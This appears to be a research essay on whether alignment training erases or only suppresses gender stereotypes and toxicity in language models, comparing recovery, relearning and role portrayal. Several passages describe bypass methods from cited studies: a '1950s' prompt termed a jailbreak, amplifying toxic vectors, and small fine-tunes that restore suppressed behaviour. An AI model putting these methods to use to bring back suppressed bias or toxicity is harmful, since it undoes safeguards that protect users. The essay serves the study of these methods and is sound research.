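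Familiarity may not be the only difference. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) trained models to reproduce the views of individual political candidates and got better results for those on the left. Reversing every position lowered the left-wing candidates' results to roughly where the right-wing ones had started. It also improved the right-wing candidates' results, but by less than expected if the models' own leaning were the whole cause, which should have brought them close to the left-wing candidates' original results. These are final scores, so they don't show whether one side also took more examples to learn. The savings formula compares two models on the same attitude, so it can account for such differences in difficulty, but only if the attitude is equally familiar to both models.

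*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards each end of several cultural-value scales, using three training methods and saving copies along the way. Repeating this with a suppressed model and a control could supply the learning curves, which would show how quickly each model moved in either direction. However, the training used multiple-choice questions, and a model can learn to pick an answer without expressing the same view in its stories.

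### A familiar attitude about another group

The stereotype that accountants are dull is about as well known as the one about nurses, and learning it probably draws on the same kind of knowledge. Researchers would have to match how common the two stereotypes are in the pretraining data and how often the models express them beforehand. The stories should also be similar in form and reveal the attitude in a similar number of words, since a pronoun is a much smaller signal than a paragraph about a dull accountant.

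The main difficulty is finding a familiar attitude the model has never held. A pretrained model may already portray accountants as dull, for example. If alignment training suppressed that attitude too, its return would also be partly recovery, and using it as the baseline would underestimate recovery in the attitude being studied.

The two attitudes may also be connected inside the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) studied how training on one political topic changes a model's stance on others. It fine-tuned four models on six topics and distinguished neurons involved in political stance generally from neurons specific to one topic.

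Attitudes that seem unrelated can still be connected. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) compared models trained towards the political left or right on their choices between pairs of literal directions. The original model chose clockwise over anticlockwise 58.5% of the time. The three right-trained models did so 63% to 66% of the time, and the three left-trained ones 46% to 53%. Only the choice between east and west didn't shift, staying within half a percentage point of 50% for every model. A researcher looking for a preference unrelated to politics might easily have picked the one for clockwise. Researchers should therefore check that training on nurses alone doesn't shift the attitude they plan to use as a baseline.

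### An arbitrary attitude about an invented group

No model can have previously held or read about an attitude toward an invented group like the Orlans. Researchers can match length and syntax by using the hospital anecdotes as templates, but they can't make the attitude as familiar as a real stereotype.

Research on *probes* offers a precedent. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a language model's internal activity. A successful probe may have found information that was already there, or it may have learned the task from its own training data, which is much the same ambiguity as recovery and relearning. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed it by also training probes on a *control task*, in which every word has a randomly assigned label. The model's activity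 can't contain those labels, so the probe has to memorise them. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A simple linear probe labelled parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, and a more complex one reached 97.3%. On the control task, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the complex one 92.8%. Their selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the complex one, so the complex probe's success was much weaker evidence about the language model. Similarly, if a suppressed model quickly learns to make nurses women but learns about Orlans almost as quickly, its speed is weak evidence that it is recovering an old attitude rather than relearning it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

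*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that random labels may produce a fairly trivial task, unlike natural language, that is best solved by pure memorisation. An arbitrary attitude has a similar flaw as a baseline. A model can learn that Orlans are stingy as an isolated fact, whereas it can learn the nurse stereotype by imitating a kind of writer it can already imitate. If alignment training had made the model quicker to imitate familiar writers, it would learn the nurse stereotype faster but not the Orlan one. The Orlan baseline would then understate the general saving, and some of that saving would look specific to nurses.

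*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. A probe that worked by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random labels, the control task, which was less than 20 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe tested, although other results suggested the opposite. This objection doesn't apply to attitudes, because there the baseline is meant to measure how fast the language model itself learns something arbitrary.

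Starting rates are harder to match with an invented group. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) examined fine-tuning on data generated without a preference for any animal. The models' probability of choosing each animal still shifted, in no consistent direction, and animals with higher starting probabilities fluctuated more (the correlation was 0.83 in one setting and 0.87 in another). This may be partly arithmetic, because adding 0.1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% by 2.5 percentage points but a probability of 1% by only 0.1 points. An attitude towards Orlans that starts near zero could therefore look more stable than one about nurses that starts at 50%. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring log-odds and by training another copy of each model on neutral stories to see how much it drifts.

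### Separate copies for each attitude

Teaching the unrelated attitude can bring back the old one. In *Stimulus specificity of concurrent recovery in the rabbit nictitating membrane response*, Weidemann and Kehoe extinguished rabbits' response to one signal, such as a tone, that had been paired with a shock. They then paired a different signal, such as a light, with the shock, and the response to the tone came back strongly. In one of the experiments by Lattal's group, however, a shock in a second chamber didn't revive rats' fear of the first.

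Researchers should therefore teach each attitude to a fresh copy of the suppressed model, which they can't do with animals such as rabbits. They should also ask the copy that learned about Orlans for stories about nurses. If the nurses in those stories are women again, the result would favour recovery. It would not if a control with the same knowledge of nurses, but never trained on the stereotype, also began to stereotype them after reading about Orlans.

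## Do prompts, role-play or internal traces show that the attitude was kept?

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so a stereotype that returns in response to a prompt can't have been relearned, unless the prompt contains examples to copy. The alternative explanation to recovery is then *portrayal*, in which the model uses its knowledge of the stereotype to play a part the prompt describes, such as a writer who thinks nursing is women's work.

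Models express attitudes on request that they don't show otherwise. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), most models rated Straattaal, a Dutch urban youth dialect, in line with stereotypes about its speakers. Qwen3-30B went against the stereotype on five of six attributes, apparently because some prompts told it to answer as a member of the group that speaks Straattaal. Its other ratings were neutral. The wording of such a prompt may also matter. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) distinguishes telling a model "You are a Hispanic woman" from telling it "Think of a Hispanic woman", on the hypothesis that the two lead to different portrayals.

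However, *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) found that giving models kinder personalities did not reliably reduce their social biases. If a model shows a bias that its assigned role doesn't call for, role-play is a poor explanation for that bias.

### Expressed and encoded gender bias

The study closest to the nurse case is *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took three open models that their developers had already instruction-trained (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it) and fine-tuned each on more than 12,000 examples adapted from five datasets about bias. The models' general ability stayed about the same.

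Their test prompts gave no gender, as in "My friend is a nurse", and the model wrote what came next. They used 14 professions and six openings ("My friend", "Someone I know" and so on), with ten continuations of each prompt, so there were 60 continuations per profession. Another model labelled each continuation female, male or neutral. The bias for a profession is

bias = (*F* − *M*) / (*F* + *M* + *N*)

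where *F*, *M* and *N* count the three labels. It runs from −1, if every continuation is about a man, to 1, if every continuation is about a woman. *Polarisation* measures how far the professions' scores lie from their average, so a model that makes everyone a woman has none. Bouchouchi and colleagues also tested sports, along with four control concepts that they expected to have little to do with gender: months, languages, diseases and colours.

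Debiasing moved Llama's score for electricians from −0.90 to −0.17 and barely changed its scores for diseases. It worked less well on Mistral. Ten continuations about a man and 50 that reveal no gender would also give a score of −0.17, so the score doesn't show that the electricians were women nearly as often as men. The continuations became more neutral overall, so some of the improvement came from mentioning gender less. A model that avoids pronouns has stopped expressing the stereotype, but we don't know which pronoun it would pick if it had to use one.

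To look for the stereotype inside the models, Bouchouchi and colleagues calculated a *gender direction* at each layer from the average difference in internal activity between paired words such as "woman" and "man". The internal gender score for nurses is the position of "My friend is a nurse" along this direction. They compared the spread of these scores with that along 200 random directions. Before debiasing, professions and sports were much more spread out along the gender direction than along the random ones, and the control concepts were not. After debiasing, the spread for professions and sports was smaller but still above the random range.

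Debiasing also preserved the order of the professions. The debiased model's internal scores matched the original model's expressed bias about as closely as the original model's internal scores did.

Recovery predicts these results, but so does the view that the model kept only knowledge. A model that kept only the knowledge that people associate nursing with women, or simply that most nurses are women, would still have to encode this somehow, and it would place nurses and electricians in the same order as the original model. It would be better evidence of recovery if the debiased model's internal scores retained a quirk of the original model, such as an unusual score for pharmacists.

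### The 1950s prompt

Bouchouchi and colleagues then asked the debiased models to describe each person as people would have in the 1950s, "reflecting common gender roles of the time". Llama's polarisation for professions rose to 0.39, close to its original 0.44. They describe the prompt as a jailbreak that reactivated the suppressed bias.

The prompt is an instruction to produce the behaviour it is supposed to uncover. A model that knows 1950s attitudes very well but doesn't hold them should also comply, because making half of its nurses men would be following the instruction badly.

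Some of the sample outputs look like portrayals of the period. The debiased Llama added that a friend who likes blue is caring and looks after her family. It continued a sentence about someone born in January by explaining that women at the time were expected to take on domestic roles. Colours and months were control concepts, so these outputs don't show an old association with a job returning. The model also wrote that boxing, which a friend loves, is traditionally associated with masculinity, which describes a stereotype rather than applying it. These are only a few examples, but they are easier to explain as portrayal than as recovery.

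Some bias scores also went above those of the original model. Lifting the suppression should bring an attitude back to roughly its old strength, whereas a portrayal can exaggerate it, depending on the prompt. It would have helped if Bouchouchi and colleagues had also tried the prompt on the original models. If the prompt had raised the original Llama's polarisation from 0.44 to 0.80, for example, the debiased model's 0.39 would look like a subdued portrayal instead of a full return.

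They also tested whether the gender direction affects what the model writes. *Directional ablation* removes the part of the model's internal activity that lies along a direction. If *h* is the activity and *v* is a direction of length one, ablation replaces *h* with

*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

at every layer and for every token. In the original Llama, this reduced polarisation for professions from 0.44 to 0.08, about as low as debiasing had. In the debiased model with the 1950s prompt, it reduced polarisation from 0.39 to 0.11.

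So both models rely on this direction when they write stereotyped continuations. But a model has to represent gender whether it is playing a sexist character or stereotyping by default, so ablation should interfere with both. Ablation may even have made it harder for the model to distinguish "she" from "he". A simple control would be to run the ablated model on "My sister is a nurse". If it lost track of the sister's gender, the ablation removed gender information in general, and the drop in polarisation would be weak evidence about the stereotype.

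### Bedtime stories

In two further tests, the models wrote bedtime stories and short texts for English learners about people in the same professions, without being asked for a stereotype. Debiasing reduced Llama's polarisation in the texts for learners from 0.28 to 0.08, but did not reduce it in the stories.

The stories are better evidence of a surviving attitude than anything the 1950s prompt produced. A request for a bedtime story about a nurse doesn't mention gender, a historical period or anyone's opinions, so the tendency appears without an obvious cue, as we would expect of an attitude. Someone who thinks the model is only portraying the attitude could reply that bedtime stories are an old-fashioned genre, so the request is itself a mild cue. Asking for science fiction or a local news report instead would test this.

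However, the bias in the stories survived debiasing rather than returning after it. The debiasing examples came mostly from benchmarks with a fixed structure, and their effect apparently didn't extend to stories. Still, if a little fine-tuning later brought the stereotype back in short continuations, the bias that had persisted in the stories would be an obvious possible source.

### When the prompt hides the subject

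A prompt can also avoid triggering suppression if it doesn't look like a question about a social group. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B on 9,232 prompts. Explicit prompts asked, for example, how strongly the model agreed that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked it to pair the words itself. An unbiased model would agree with almost none of the explicit statements and make the stereotyped pairing about half the time.

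| | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts: biased answers | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit prompts: biased answers | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model holds back only when it represents the words as being about race. They tested this on the 8B versions by copying the internal activity for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The copied activity favoured colour in the aligned model and slightly favoured race in the base model. Fine-tuning the aligned model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms reduced its implicit bias from 97.3% to 42.4%.

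This looks like recovery, since nobody asked the model to play a part and the association appeared once the prompt no longer triggered the suppression. But the association may not be about people. When the prompts made clear that the words were colours, the aligned 70B model still gave biased answers 93.6% of the time. With names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the figure was 38.5%, which is below chance. A surviving disposition also doesn't explain why the bias rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly take it as racial. That is reasonable for measuring harm, but too broad for deciding whether an attitude towards a group survived.

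Dialect is a better hidden cue because it concerns a speaker. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, gave Llama 3 8B tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English. They then measured which adjectives the model expected after "He is". The score for an adjective *t* is the average over all pairs of

log [P(*t* | African American English tweet) / P(*t* | Standard American English version)]

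so a score of zero means that the dialect makes no difference. The base model associated both very favourable and very unfavourable adjectives with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. Three methods of preference training left this pattern largely intact. Associations with racial groups that the prompt named openly were easier to change.

One of these methods raised the adjectives' scores by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.031, so nearly all of them rose by similar amounts and the differences between them were preserved. The contrast with openly named groups is less clear for tweets that didn't match in meaning, where the standard deviation of the changes was 0.201, close to the 0.232 for named groups. The training data also concerned helpfulness and harmlessness in general, so it may have contained little that could change an attitude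 to dialect. With those reservations, Barnhart and colleagues provide good evidence that an attitude can outlast alignment training and appear without a request, but, as with the bedtime stories, the attitude hadn't gone away and come back.

A larger audit shows how much the result can depend on the task. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven models about 45,000 prompts in seven formats and measured the share of each model's answers that were stereotypical, excluding refusals. GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.00 when deciding which of two people should get authority or resources, and 0.574 when completing sentences. It refused 22.9% of the decision prompts and 1.6% of the sentence-completion prompts.

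Kumar and colleagues conclude that alignment suppresses stereotypes in tasks that look like bias tests and leaves them intact in others. The models' refusals fit this better than their answers do. Across all seven models, the decisions they did answer were more stereotyped than the sentences they completed (0.980 against 0.815), even though the decision task is more obviously a bias test. The audit covered only finished models, so it can't show what they did before alignment training.

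Some of its tasks measure knowledge rather than attitude. In one, the model had to choose the caste of a person who "was considered pure and sacred". Brahmin is the correct answer because the question is about what people in a caste society believe, so even a model without any attitude to caste should choose it.

### Toxic language after preference training

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines how alignment training reduces toxic language in GPT2-medium, a small model by current standards. The paper identifies sets of weights, called toxic vectors, that make insults and swear words more likely when active. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, reduced the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed the toxic vectors. Many small changes elsewhere in the network had made them less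 active.

Lee and colleagues then made seven of these vectors easier to activate by multiplying the weights that trigger them by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458. They had used no new training data, so the model can't have relearned anything. They concluded that DPO bypasses toxic behaviour without removing it.

This shows that the model could still produce toxic language, but not that it was still inclined to do so. Boosting the weights for swear words tenfold might make almost any model swear, even one that knows the words but has never used them unprompted. Testing the same boost on such a model would show how much of the effect depends on earlier toxic behavior.

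Later work found that the toxic vectors explained only a small part of DPO's effect. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, examined four models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They set the activity of the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to its level after DPO, which reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from toxicity, and the others moved towards it.

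Yang and colleagues measured how widely DPO's changes were spread across neurons. From this they infer that DPO only thinly masks harmful capabilities, and that a small disturbance anywhere could bring them back. But a change spread over thousands of neurons might be harder to undo than one concentrated in a few.

Removing more of the internal difference between toxic and harmless text seems to slow rebound. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, trained a small classifier to tell toxic from harmless continuations using the model's internal activity, while training the model to make the two indistinguishable. Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples, or on 1,000 harmless ones, restored less toxicity than it did in models detoxified with DPO and other existing methods.

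This result is consistent with recovery, because earlier methods evidently left something behind that helps toxicity return. But a model that no longer distinguishes toxic from harmless text internally may also have lost knowledge about toxicity, which would make relearning slower. If the same method were used on stereotypes about nurses, it could remove the knowledge of those stereotypes that developers want to keep.

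Findings about DPO also may not hold for other kinds of alignment training. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six preference-training methods to three models and checked how easily a simple classifier could tell preferred answers from rejected ones by the models' internal activity. Two methods made this easier and two made little difference. The other two, including DPO, made it harder in two of the three models. A finding that one method bypasses toxicity therefore doesn't show that another method, or Bouchouchi and colleagues' fine-tuning on examples, bypasses a stereotype.

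### What probes, ablations and uncued tests can establish

Even a probe that passes a control task shows only that a model's internal activity contains some information, not that the model uses it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) compared the internal features that a truthfulness probe relied on with those that affected Gemma-2-9B's answers, and found that they overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features shared by both changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features that only the probe used and 1% for random ones.

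A probe that finds no trace of the nurse stereotype also doesn't prove that training erased it. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found activity that changed the models' answers even though probes could read little from it.

Ablation comes closer to showing what a model uses, because researchers change the model and measure the effect. But removing one direction may leave the same information in another. For example, a model might represent nurses as (2, 1) and electricians as (−2, −1), and a probe might find the direction (1, 0). Ablating that direction leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which a new probe can still tell apart. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends training a new probe after every ablation. Doing so matters most when ablation has no effect, since the model may be using the remaining copy. In Bouchouchi and colleagues' experiment,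 ablation had a large effect, so the main uncertainty is what else it removed.

Researchers could also try to separate recovery from portrayal by removing the internal features that represent the part the model is playing, such as a speaker from the 1950s, rather than those that represent gender. They would first have to find these features, as others have found persona features for villains. If removing them restored the gender balance among the debiased model's nurses but didn't change the original model's default stereotype, the 1950s prompt had probably produced a portrayal. If the debiased model still stereotyped nurses, it didn't need the part to do so.

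Only an uncued behavioural test measures an attitude directly, but it can't identify the mechanism, and its result may hold only for the format tested. Adding internal measurements doesn't always identify the mechanism either. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained models with DPO against a toxicity probe but couldn't determine whether the training had removed toxic reasoning or only toxic outputs.

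### Controls for prompts

The simplest control is to ask for an attitude the model has never shown. Researchers could tell the debiased model to describe people the way someone would in a country where nursing is men's work, or where everyone is afraid of accountants. If it did this as readily as it followed the 1950s prompt, its answers to the 1950s prompt would be very weak evidence of a stored attitude.

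If the debiased model responds unequally to the two prompts, interpreting the result would require a second model. Suppose 95% of the debiased model's nurses are women under the 1950s prompt, and 30% are still women under the reversed prompt. That 30% could be a remnant of the old attitude, or the model may just have read much less about countries where nursing is men's work. If a model with the same knowledge that never had the attitude also made 30% of its nurses women under the reversed prompt, familiarity would be enough to explain the unequal response. If it made only 10% of them women, the debiased model's past would be the better explanation.

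Other prompts could interfere with suppression without asking the model to express an attitude or play a role. Finnish and Turkish use the same pronoun for men and women, so translating a paragraph about a nurse from either language into English often forces a model to choose a gendered pronoun. Translation would also reduce the problem of neutral continuations, because the model couldn't avoid gender so easily. Researchers would need to check that the original model stereotyped in translation and that debiasing had stopped the stereotyping in some other format. If the stereotype then appeared only in translation, the suppression was probably limited to certain formats.

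The 1950s prompt could be a better test if researchers used it on jobs whose gender balance has changed since then. Most American vets were men in the 1950s and most are women now, and vets are among the professions that Bouchouchi and colleagues tested. Suppose the original model portrayed vets as women by default and debiasing evened out the split. If the 1950s prompt then produced mostly male vets, the model would be portraying the period, whereas mostly female vets would more likely come from its old default.
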